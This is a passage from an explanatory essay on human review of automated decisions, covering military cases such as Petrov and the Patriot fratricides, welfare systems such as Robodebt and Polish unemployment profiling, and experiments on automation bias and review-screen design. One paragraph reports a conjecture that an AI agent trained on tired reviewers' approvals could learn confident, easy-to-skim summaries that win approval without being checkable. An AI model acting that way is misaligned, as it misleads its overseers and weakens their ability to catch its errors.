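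The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An operator had also linked the airliner to a military transponder code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. The investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack led people to distort what they saw. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct output. It is a doubtful example of algorithm aversion, because the crew misread the data rather than deciding not to trust it. The captain had to act on what people told him, with no chance to check it against the computer's altitude reading.

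During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry also found that the classification criteria were too broad and that the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

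The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software recognised all nine missiles but mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 alarms would be false. An operator who had learned that alarms are nearly always right would have to unlearn that within a minute, with only the same screen to go by.

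Both crews were inevitably under time pressure, because a real missile or fighter would have reached them within minutes. Their institutions could not have given them more time but could have provided better displays, narrower criteria, working links to other radars and practice with false alarms.

### Why Petrov could doubt the alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual example of a human who corrected a machine. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty at the command centre for satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors.

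Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a massive strike, not five missiles. He knew how the system could fail, because he was an engineer who had worked on its procedures, and he knew that the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. Ground-based radar, which was independent of the system, showed nothing. The reviewers of the Minab target had no comparable evidence, and the Patriot crew had very little.

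He also had a few minutes to think about a single alarm, and its consequences were obvious. His task was to judge and report it, so he could express doubt without defying an order to fire. The decision was still hard, and he told the journalist David Hoffman that he had put his odds of being right at no better than even.

Building a policy on Petrov's example would be rash. Much of the story comes from his own recollection years later, and we can't know what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the alarm. People also admire his doubt because the alarm was false. During a real attack, an officer with the same doubts would have used up several of the few minutes his government had. Petrov was right to judge that a fault in a new warning system was far more likely than a surprise attack with five missiles. But that judgement depended on particular knowledge that another officer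 on the same shift might not have had.

### The moral crumple zone

Petrov's superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly during the alarm. He said that rewarding him would have meant admitting to faults in the system, for which more senior people were responsible.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame for a failure, even after having only limited control, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts concentrated on the errors of the people at the controls,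 although the design of the automation had left them with confusing information when they suddenly had to take over.

Elish works from a small number of cases, so her article doesn't show how often this happens. It does explain why an institution might keep a human approval step that catches few errors. The signature identifies a responsible person, and everyone else can use it to deflect blame. An officer who approved the Minab target because of a confidently worded file would fit her description, as would an analyst with 20 seconds for each name. Punishing only the officer or the analyst would not fix the database, the deadline or the staff shortage.

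Her argument doesn't excuse everyone. Someone who sets the pace, cuts the review staff or bypasses a warning has real control over the outcome, and often has more time to think than the person who gives final approval. Albergotti's sources call Minab a human error and not an AI error, which is fair but incomplete. It doesn't distinguish the mistake of the officer who had no reason to doubt the file from that of the commander who had been told that the files were old.

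## Does human review work better in public administration?

A benefits official who doubts a recommendation can ask the person concerned, which the reviewers of the Minab target could not do. She can request a payslip, wait for it to arrive, and reverse the decision the next month if she was wrong. Human review should therefore work better in public administration than in wartime targeting. In one well-studied American case, reviewers did catch many of the software's errors. But in Poland and the Netherlands, officials had too little time, information or freedom to disagree, and in Australia the government largely removed officials from the process.

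### Who sets the pace

In public administration, politicians and managers, rather than attackers, set the deadlines, often by promising results before they know how long the work takes. In December 2022, the British government promised to clear more than 90,000 older asylum claims by the end of 2023. Legislatures set deadlines too. Under European Union rules that have applied since June 2026, authorities normally have twelve weeks to complete an asylum procedure at the border, including any appeal. Staff cuts also leave less time for each case. In early 2025, the US Social Security Administration announced that it would shrink from about 57,000 employees to 50,000. If the number of claims stays the same, each remaining employee has about 14% more work.

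Some of the time pressure is inherent. A child may be in danger tonight, and a man whom a police camera has matched to a watchlist will be out of sight in a minute. But even in child protection, the number of families an agency can visit depends on its budget. Nearly all the pressure in the cases below was induced, so the governments could have reduced it.

### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to estimate her income each fortnight. If the estimate differed from what she had reported, the software automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

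Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The software spreads her wages over the whole year, calculates that she earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, and issues a demand for repayment. The method gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

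The department had compared tax and benefit records for years. It used to pick out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and a compliance officer checked each one. By late 2016, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Even at ten minutes a file, checking them would have taken almost 90 people working full time. Instead, recipients had to prove that the estimate was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which Australia's financial regulator summarises the official inquiry, describes a rushed launch and a "quest for savings".

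Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices under Robodebt. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of at most about A$4,300 each. The scheme used no machine learning. The inquiry described it as a system of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

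Putting a person back at the end of the process to approve each letter would probably have achieved little. The software did the arithmetic correctly, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, she would have needed the fortnightly payslips and enough authority to say that averaging did not prove a debt.

Members of an administrative tribunal had both, and they caught the error. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many cases. But each ruling helped only one person, and the department kept using the method for everyone else. It did not stop raising debts solely on this basis until November 2019.

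### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, used a machine-learning model trained on past applications to score each new one for the risk of mistakes or fraud. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

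One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. An official who saw only the score could not have known that nationality had contributed to it, let alone corrected for it.

The handling of cases after selection did even more damage. Under an all-or-nothing rule, parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves had to return the entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. An official could therefore read a file carefully, find a minor gap in the paperwork and ruin a family by following the rule. Appeals often failed because the highest administrative court upheld the strict interpretation until 2019. In December 2020, the parliamentary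 inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticized parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month.

The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, but we can't attribute all of their losses to the model. Fraud teams also stopped payments to groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. People made those decisions and might have made them without any software.

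### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. It used a simple points system with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, and a job-centre employee, called a client counsellor, filled in the rest during an interview. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, and in practice most of them were offered no support.

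Counsellors could change the result, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of the system's abolition, most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. In ministry statistics from December 2014, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less.

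Disagreeing also took more work than agreeing. When counsellors changed a profile, but not when they accepted it, they had to type a justification and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. Britain's Home Office has used a similar arrangement in software that recommends action in immigration cases. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Written reasons help to spot careless or prejudiced overrides, but requiring them only for disagreement gives an official with a long queue an incentive to agree.

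The 0.58% figure nevertheless understates the counsellors' influence, because they also chose the answers that went into the software. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she thought employers were rejecting someone for having no address. Some counsellors entered whatever answers would put a homeless person in the third profile. Others adjusted profiles to what the unemployed person wanted. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer's decision as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis.

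In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work. Poland's audit office found that the system could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 on the narrower ground that parliament should have decided which data it could use. The government then abolished the system.

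Two of these three systems used no machine learning, including Robodebt, which issued half a million notices. A simple rule is easier to inspect than a learned model, but only for people who can see it. The Polish ministry refused to publish its scoring rules until a court ordered it to in 2016.

### What an override rate can and can't tell us

It is tempting to read the Polish figure as proof that counsellors were rubber-stamping. The interview times make that plausible, but the override rate alone could equally come from excellent software. As before, *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *H* and *F* are the shares of wrong and correct ones that reviewers reject. Then

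override rate = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

This is one equation with three unknowns, so very different offices can have the same rate. The table shows two hypothetical offices that each handle 10,000 cases.

| | Good software, attentive reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 54 | 54 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 4 | 4 |
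| Override rate | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| Errors that pass | 6 | 946 |

The most useful additional evidence would come from cases that reviewers accepted. If an experienced official took 200 of them at random and decided each afresh, without seeing the software's result, she would find about 19 errors in the second office and probably none in the first. Doing the same with the overridden cases would show how many overrides were mistakes. An agency could also insert test files with known errors and count how many the reviewers reject. Records of how long each file was open would help explain a poor result, although a long time doesn't prove that the reviewer examined the file carefully.

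This works best for questions whose answers someone can look up, such as what a claimant earned in March. It is harder with predictions. If the Polish software put a woman in the third profile and she was still unemployed a year later, the prediction would look correct even if she had stayed unemployed because the job centre offered her nothing. To test whether the lack of support was responsible, the ministry would have needed to offer full support to some people in the third profile, preferably chosen at random, and compare their results with those of the rest.

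A high override rate does not prove that human review works well either. Reviewers may reject correct recommendations out of prejudice or excessive caution, which raises the rate and makes decisions worse.

### Two recent examples

In April 2025, the British Home Office published an evaluation of a tool that uses a language model to summarise interviews with asylum seekers. The tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case in the pilot, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office removed these summaries from the pilot, so we can't tell how many of them a caseworker would have caught. That number matters most, because someone who relies on a summary to save 23 minutes doesn't read the transcript closely enough to notice everything the summary leaves out.

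The time saved could still improve decisions if caseworkers spent it on the parts of an interview that the summary shows are decisive. But they might instead have to use it to meet a higher daily quota. The average time saved doesn't show how the time is used, so an evaluation would have to compare the quality of decisions made with and without the tool.

In Australia, the rules may prevent people from overriding newer assessment systems. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) about automated decisions on support for vulnerable people, a reviewer in the department or at the tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If this is correct, no reviewer can replace the system's decision with her own. A new assessment might produce a different result if the first one contained a factual mistake, but if the scoring itself is unfair, reassessing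 the same facts will produce the same unfair result. By contrast, the tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's averaging could cancel the debt they were reviewing.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) contains the best-known argument that governments should stop relying on such reviewers. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for this oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful".

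Green argues that none of these approaches works as promised. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "approve", and many of the most controversial systems already have a human making the final decision. Discretion doesn't help if people use it badly. American judges, for example, often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and some studies found that they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. No policy he examined precisely defines "meaningful" oversight, and the usual remedies have worked poorly. In several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

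Green then argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it makes a flawed tool look safe. Officials can praise the software for being more objective than people, and when critics object, they can point to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, they can blame that person. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false face recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green cites Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, which describes the same pattern.

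Green's clearest example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a score that predicts reoffending, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences.

The evidence for his first claim is strong, but some of it allows a milder reading. He cites a 2019 study by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of live face recognition by the London police, in which officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Of 42 matches, officers considered 26 credible and tried to stop the people concerned. Four disappeared into the crowd, 14 were the wrong person and 8 were the right one. Officers trusted the system far too much, and their review was a poor safeguard, since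 they were wrong about most of the people they stopped. But they also rejected 16 matches. If those were false, the review was still a useful filter, because it spared 16 people a police stop and raised the share of correct matches from about one in five to more than one in three.

It is also hard to tell when a judge is wrong to override a risk score. A score may predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, but judges must consider other things too, so some overrides may be justified. It is much harder to justify treating Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score.

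Green's second claim, that oversight policies lend legitimacy to bad tools, rests mostly on examples. To test it, researchers would have to check whether governments adopt more flawed systems where such policies exist. The Dutch and Polish systems fit his account, since both had officials who were supposed to examine the software's output, but Robodebt does not, because the government removed most of the human checks before launching it. A government that wants to save money may not need the appearance of oversight to adopt a bad system. In that case, abolishing weak oversight rules would leave people with even less protection, unless something better replaced them. Green agrees that simply dropping oversight would be wrong and wants agencies to justify a system publicly before they use it.

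### Child-protection workers who caught the errors

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's child-protection hotline, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, a tool trained on the county's past cases has given each referral a score from 1 to 20. It labels cases "mandatory" if they have the highest predicted risk that a child will be removed from home, but a worker can still reject them with a supervisor's approval.

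After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong data, often zeros, so some families had received the wrong score. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to study how workers respond to wrong scores, because no ethics board would let them deliberately show false scores to people deciding about real children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 referrals, recalculating the scores and comparing them with what the workers had seen and done.

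Workers were best at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had chosen well. In cases that should have received the "mandatory" label, the screen-in rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the fault had lowered that score by more than 12 points.

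They did less well at protecting families from false alarms. They screened in 57% of the cases labelled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. They therefore overrode mistaken labels more often than labels overall, but most of the wrongly labelled families still got an investigation. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, since the score was never meant to be the only reason to act.

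The workers did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they screened in 71% of the cases that qualified for the "mandatory" label, up from 58%, while the share of all cases screened in stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that racial disparities had grown, whereas they had grown in some of the studies of judges.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think review worked here partly because the workers heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. When the tool wrongly counted a family's earlier contacts with the agency as zero, workers could still easily find the correct information. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. The tool didn't explain its scores, which may have encouraged workers to check the records. But Dutch officials received no explanation either, so the lack of one can't by itself account for the different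 results.

Green mentions this study as an exception, but it addresses only part of his argument. The study defines an error as a difference between the score displayed and the score the same tool should have produced, so it shows that workers can notice faulty data, but not whether they would notice that the tool is unfair to a type of family even when the data are right. It also includes no review times, so we can't say whether the workers would have done as well in a five-minute Polish interview. Workers hired after the launch may lack the experience that helped their colleagues.

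But the study weakens one step in Green's reasoning. He argues that if a tool needs a significant number of human overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That is right when reviewers have no more information than the software. But a tool can be useful in most cases and still need a person who has information it lacks, as the reviewers in Allegheny County did because they had heard the call.

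### Appeals, and the people who don't make them

A wrong benefit decision is easier to correct than a mistaken military strike, since the agency can repay the money and apologise. But that usually requires the person affected to learn of the decision, understand why it is wrong and find the time to contest it. Green objects that a right to human intervention after the fact puts this burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right.

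According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, Robodebt letters did not explain how Australia's welfare department had calculated the debt, so recipients could not easily tell that it was wrong. Some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia. The department was supposed to exempt or help vulnerable people, but the markers that identified them in its files often lapsed. In Poland, which sorted unemployed people into profiles, one unemployed man told researchers that he did not know which profile he had, or even what the profiles were. There was also no procedure for him to appeal.

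The number of successful appeals is as ambiguous as an override rate. Suppose an agency sends 100,000 debt notices, 10,000 of them wrong, and 3% of the people who get a wrong notice appeal and win. The agency can report that it had to cancel only 0.3% of its notices, even though 9,700 wrong notices still stand.

Errors in public administration can be harder to discover than errors in war. The strike on the school in Minab left rubble, missile fragments and a list of names, and reporters were investigating it within days. There is no such evidence when a woman never hears about a training course she could have taken. Repayment also does not undo all the harm. Information Age reports that people took out loans or drained their pension savings to pay debts they did not owe.

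*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the official who uses the software. Ji wants researchers also to ask whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it, and argues that disadvantaged people are the least able to cope with the consequences of a wrong decision. The criticism applies to most of the experiments described earlier, which measured how often a reviewer was right. A claimant can sometimes supply the one fact that neither the reviewer nor the software has, but only if the agency tells her in its letter what it believes about her.

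Even a well-used appeal system corrects cases one by one. Someone also has to notice that a hundred successful appeals have the same cause, and have the authority to stop the software producing the errors. Terry Carney, a legal scholar who ruled against Robodebt debts as a member of the tribunal, concludes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms following the scheme protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, but do little about its deeper structural causes.

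## Which design features help a reviewer think under pressure?

An appeal comes only after a wrong decision has taken effect, but better design might help the reviewer catch the error before then. Human-centred design here means fitting a system's pace, display and division of tasks to what people can do. It covers the screen, how many cases each reviewer handles, and what happens to reviewers who object.

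The layout of a screen can change what a reviewer thinks the job is. Faas and colleagues ran workshops with twelve experienced graders, one of whom said that the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits, although the task was to oversee the AI. The participants then worked in four groups to design their own screens on paper. Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test and kept only a button to finish the task. All four added ways to sort or group the tests so that reviewers could start with the most important ones. Faas and colleagues did not test whether reviewers catch more errors on such screens.

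### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each AI recommendation. Instead, they form a general impression of how good the system is and then follow or ignore it. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts this habit at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

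In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had unlimited time to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants worked without it. Others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, and one version of this design also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

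| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who were right when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's suggestion. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one of them.

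Forcing also seems to have slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. The two groups with AI were about equally accurate overall, even though the forced group did better when the AI was wrong. The difference is a rough calculation from the averages and could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points on wrong recommendations and lowers it by 5 on correct ones, so it improves overall accuracy only where more than about a fifth of recommendations are wrong. At an agency where 2% are wrong, forcing is justified only if missing an error is at least 13 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation. That is easy to believe when the decision is whether to strike an inhabited building, but harder when it is whether to give someone a place on a training course.

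### Judgement before advice, with a timer running

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested one of these designs under time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of the puzzles, a valid but second-best one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle. It turned red at zero and ran into negative numbers, but it did not stop them.

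| | AI first, no timer | Own answer first, no timer | AI first, timer | Own answer first, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong or second-best | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 79 | 41 | 55 |
| Average score (best answer 1, second-best ½) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

With a timer, people who saw the AI's answer first agreed with far more of its poor advice, but without a timer the order made no significant difference. This is better evidence than the face-matching experiment that time pressure can increase automation bias, because 40% of the advice was poor and participants met it repeatedly. The measure does include people who would have reached the same poor answer alone, but that can't easily explain why the timer mattered so much more when the AI's answer came first.

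People who answered before seeing the AI took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, about a third more time, and their average score per puzzle was nearly the same. In 20 minutes, a person at that pace would finish about 22 puzzles and score 17 points, whereas someone who saw the AI first would finish 29 and score 22. Showing the AI first is the better design when patients are waiting and second-best treatment is acceptable, but the extra 14 seconds are worth taking when a wrong approval can kill someone.

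In a first experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off in five-minute blocks. Participants who had worked with the timer kept working fast after it was turned off. If staff do the same, an office that relaxes its quotas may not get careful review again right away.

Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the system's output only works if they have something to judge. A caseworker can read a claimant's file before she sees the fraud score, but a commander can't form a view of a building before software picks it out of thousands of images, because he doesn't yet know it exists. Designers could instead show him the image without the software's label and ask what he sees.

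### When explanations help

Explanations are supposed to let a reviewer spot bad reasoning. In the experiment with the meals, the AI made mistakes when it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that one was missing. Yet only 8% of answers were right in these cases. Buçinca and colleagues think people take an explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking what is in it. Their experiment had no group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanation made matters worse or just didn't help.

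An explanation covers what the software took into account, and it is hard to notice what it leaves out. Even so, *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations led soldiers to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Explanations probably help most when the reviewer can compare them with something the software did not produce. For example, a caseworker has nothing to check if the explanation is "High risk because of similarity to past fraud", but she can look up a number if it is "High risk because declared income differs from bank data".

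People may work through an explanation more carefully when part of it is left out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected mistakes in short texts. Participants received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. In both tasks, people could check the suggested solution on the spot, which they cannot do with a fraud prediction.

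Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if developers train an AI agent on its users' approvals, and the users are tired, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agent's explanations would then become more likely to win approval without becoming easier to check. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to prefer plain evidence. Conklin and colleagues cite a long-term study of analysts in a working cybersecurity centre, which likewise recommends showing them evidence instead of recommendations.

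### Confidence as a way to sort cases

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 90% of the recommendations marked as 90% certain are correct. Showing reviewers this number may help little. In the meal experiment, people who saw it did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

The AI's confidence score may be more useful for deciding which cases people look at. The imaginary agency with 3,000 recommendations a day had enough staff to check 360 of them properly. If the 360 least certain recommendations have an average confidence of 90%, and that figure is calibrated, they will contain about 36 errors. Careful reviewers would catch 32 of these, while reviewers rushing through all 3,000 recommendations would catch only 24 errors. One workshop participant wanted to start with the tests where the AI was least confident, "where they need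 me most".

This method can fail because confidence usually depends on the data being right. Software can correctly calculate a 96% chance that a building matches a database entry even though the entry is wrong. Sorting by confidence would put that target near the bottom of the reviewer's list.

### The age of the data and the other reading

The database entry for the school in Minab was years out of date, so an obvious remedy is to show reviewers when each fact was last observed. The date of the last edit can mislead them. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake in 2025, the file looks new, but the claim that a building is a barracks may still date from 2013. The display should also show where each fact came from, because a reviewer who sees only the titles of three reports will count them as three sources even if all three copied the same entry.

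An entry's age matters because the chance that it is out of date grows over time. If one site in a thousand changes from military to civilian use each year, an entry confirmed a month ago has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being out of date for that reason. For an entry confirmed 13 years ago, the chance is about 1 in 77, more than 150 times as high. The rate is invented, but the ratio would be much the same for any low, steady rate. A reviewer who has only a minute should therefore use it to check the older entry.

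A date gives the reviewer a reason to doubt but doesn't show her what else might be true. A screen can do that by setting out a rival hypothesis and the evidence that would count against the recommendation. Evidence is useful when it is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. A long, flat-roofed building fits a barracks and a school about equally well, so seeing one does almost nothing to help her choose between them, however closely it matches the file. Football markings and a gate onto a public street are much more likely at a school. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals for agents include short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", and screens that offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

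The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* gives some indirect evidence on the number of options. Its 274 participants could select one, two, four or six of the six actions on the screen. Those with one option decided faster and felt less responsible for the crash than the others. Going from two options to four or six made no further difference. People with one option also chose better, but only because the simulated AI always left the correct action selectable in the rounds that counted. The experiment therefore can't show whether a second option helps people catch an error.

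None of these experiments tested whether it helps to show reviewers the age of the data or a rival hypothesis. The case for both features rests on the Minab failures and on logic. Showing the data's age requires somebody to record when each fact was last observed, which is a lot of work for a database built up by hand over decades. If the software attaches a far-fetched alternative to every target, people will learn to skip that part of the screen.

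### One target on two screens

An analyst with 60 seconds to review each proposed target might be shown a building on the edge of a military base. It was a barracks in 2013, when its use was last recorded. It has since been walled off from the base and turned into a school.

The first screen shows a recent satellite image with a box around the building, the label "barracks", a confidence of 96%, a suggested weapon and a single button marked "approve". The second screen shows the same image next to one from 2013, at the same scale. A line above the images states that nobody has confirmed the building's use since 2013. Text below them offers an alternative, that the building may have been in civilian use since it was separated from the base, which would be consistent with a dividing wall, a street entrance or play areas. The reviewer can approve the target, reject it or hold it for verification,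 but must (whichever button they choose) briefly state what shows the building's use since 2013.

| Seconds | First screen | Second screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Reads the label and the confidence figure | Learns that the classification is 13 years old |
| 10–35 | Checks that the box and the coordinates match | Compares the images and sees a new wall and gate |
| 35–45 | Checks that the weapon suits the building | Reads the alternative and finds markings in the yard |
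| 45–60 | Approves | Can't name any evidence since 2013, and holds the target |

The timings are guesses, and real analysts might miss the wall. But on the first screen, even a careful analyst has little chance of catching the error. The label matches the file, so everything she can check appears correct, but the file is wrong. She might notice the gate if she zoomed in, but she has no older image to compare it with. The screen lets her complete only an approval, so if she has a doubt, she must leave the program and phone someone while the time runs out.

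On the second screen she discovers that she doesn't know what the building is. Finding out that it is a school would take longer than a minute, so this discovery is useful only if "hold" sends the target to someone who has that time, and if her superiors don't count holds against her. She also has to be required to give a reason for approvals, or agreeing becomes the easier choice, as it was for the Polish counsellors. The wording of the question matters too, because a hurried analyst who is asked only for a reason can type "as per file", whereas a question about evidence since 2013 makes her look for some or admit that she has none.

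Even the second screen can show only information already in the system, and at Minab the analyst's warning never reached the official database. If 600 of 1,000 targets had entries as old as this one, the reviewer would see the same line on most of her screens and might soon stop reading it, like the submarine crew with alerts that never clear. Holding each of the 600 for a ten-minute check would take 100 hours of work.

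### The work around the screen

A good screen can't help much if the reviewer has 300 cases that day. With six productive hours, a limit of 120 cases would give her three minutes for each. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks and rotation between jobs, including between versions of the same job with and without AI. Rotation is a sensible response to fading attention, but Bainbridge's plant operators needed time to get a feel for the process before they took over. A caseworker with unrelated files can rotate easily, but someone following an agent halfway through a long task would hand over to a colleague who doesn't know what the agent has done.

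Mitchell and colleagues suggest that AI agents ask for approval less often. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, stopping earlier only before a consequential step. Software would check whatever needs no judgement. This should reduce approval fatigue if someone has correctly listed the consequential steps in advance.

They also want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. The West Point experiment gives some support for this, since participants probably missed more of the AI's errors because they were poor at recognizing aircraft than because they deferred to the AI. Practicing for half a day a week takes up a tenth of an office's review capacity. Training on known errors should take less time, and reviewers who have seen ten cases of averaged income or outdated maps know what to look for.

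An office can also plant errors in the daily work to measure how many reviewers catch. This could also help them catch more, because people are readier to object when errors are common. At the agency, each of the ten reviewers sees 300 recommendations a day, 6 of them wrong. If managers added 26 realistic but wrong recommendations to each reviewer's daily work, about 10% of the total would be wrong. By the earlier signal detection calculation, an ideal reviewer who couldn't tell planted errors from real ones would then catch 46% of the real ones instead of 17%. Across the agency, that would be 28 a day instead of 10. But each reviewer would spend an extra half an hour a day, and the agency would wrongly reject about 50 correct recommendations a day instead of 5. It would also have to make sure that no planted recommendation took effect.

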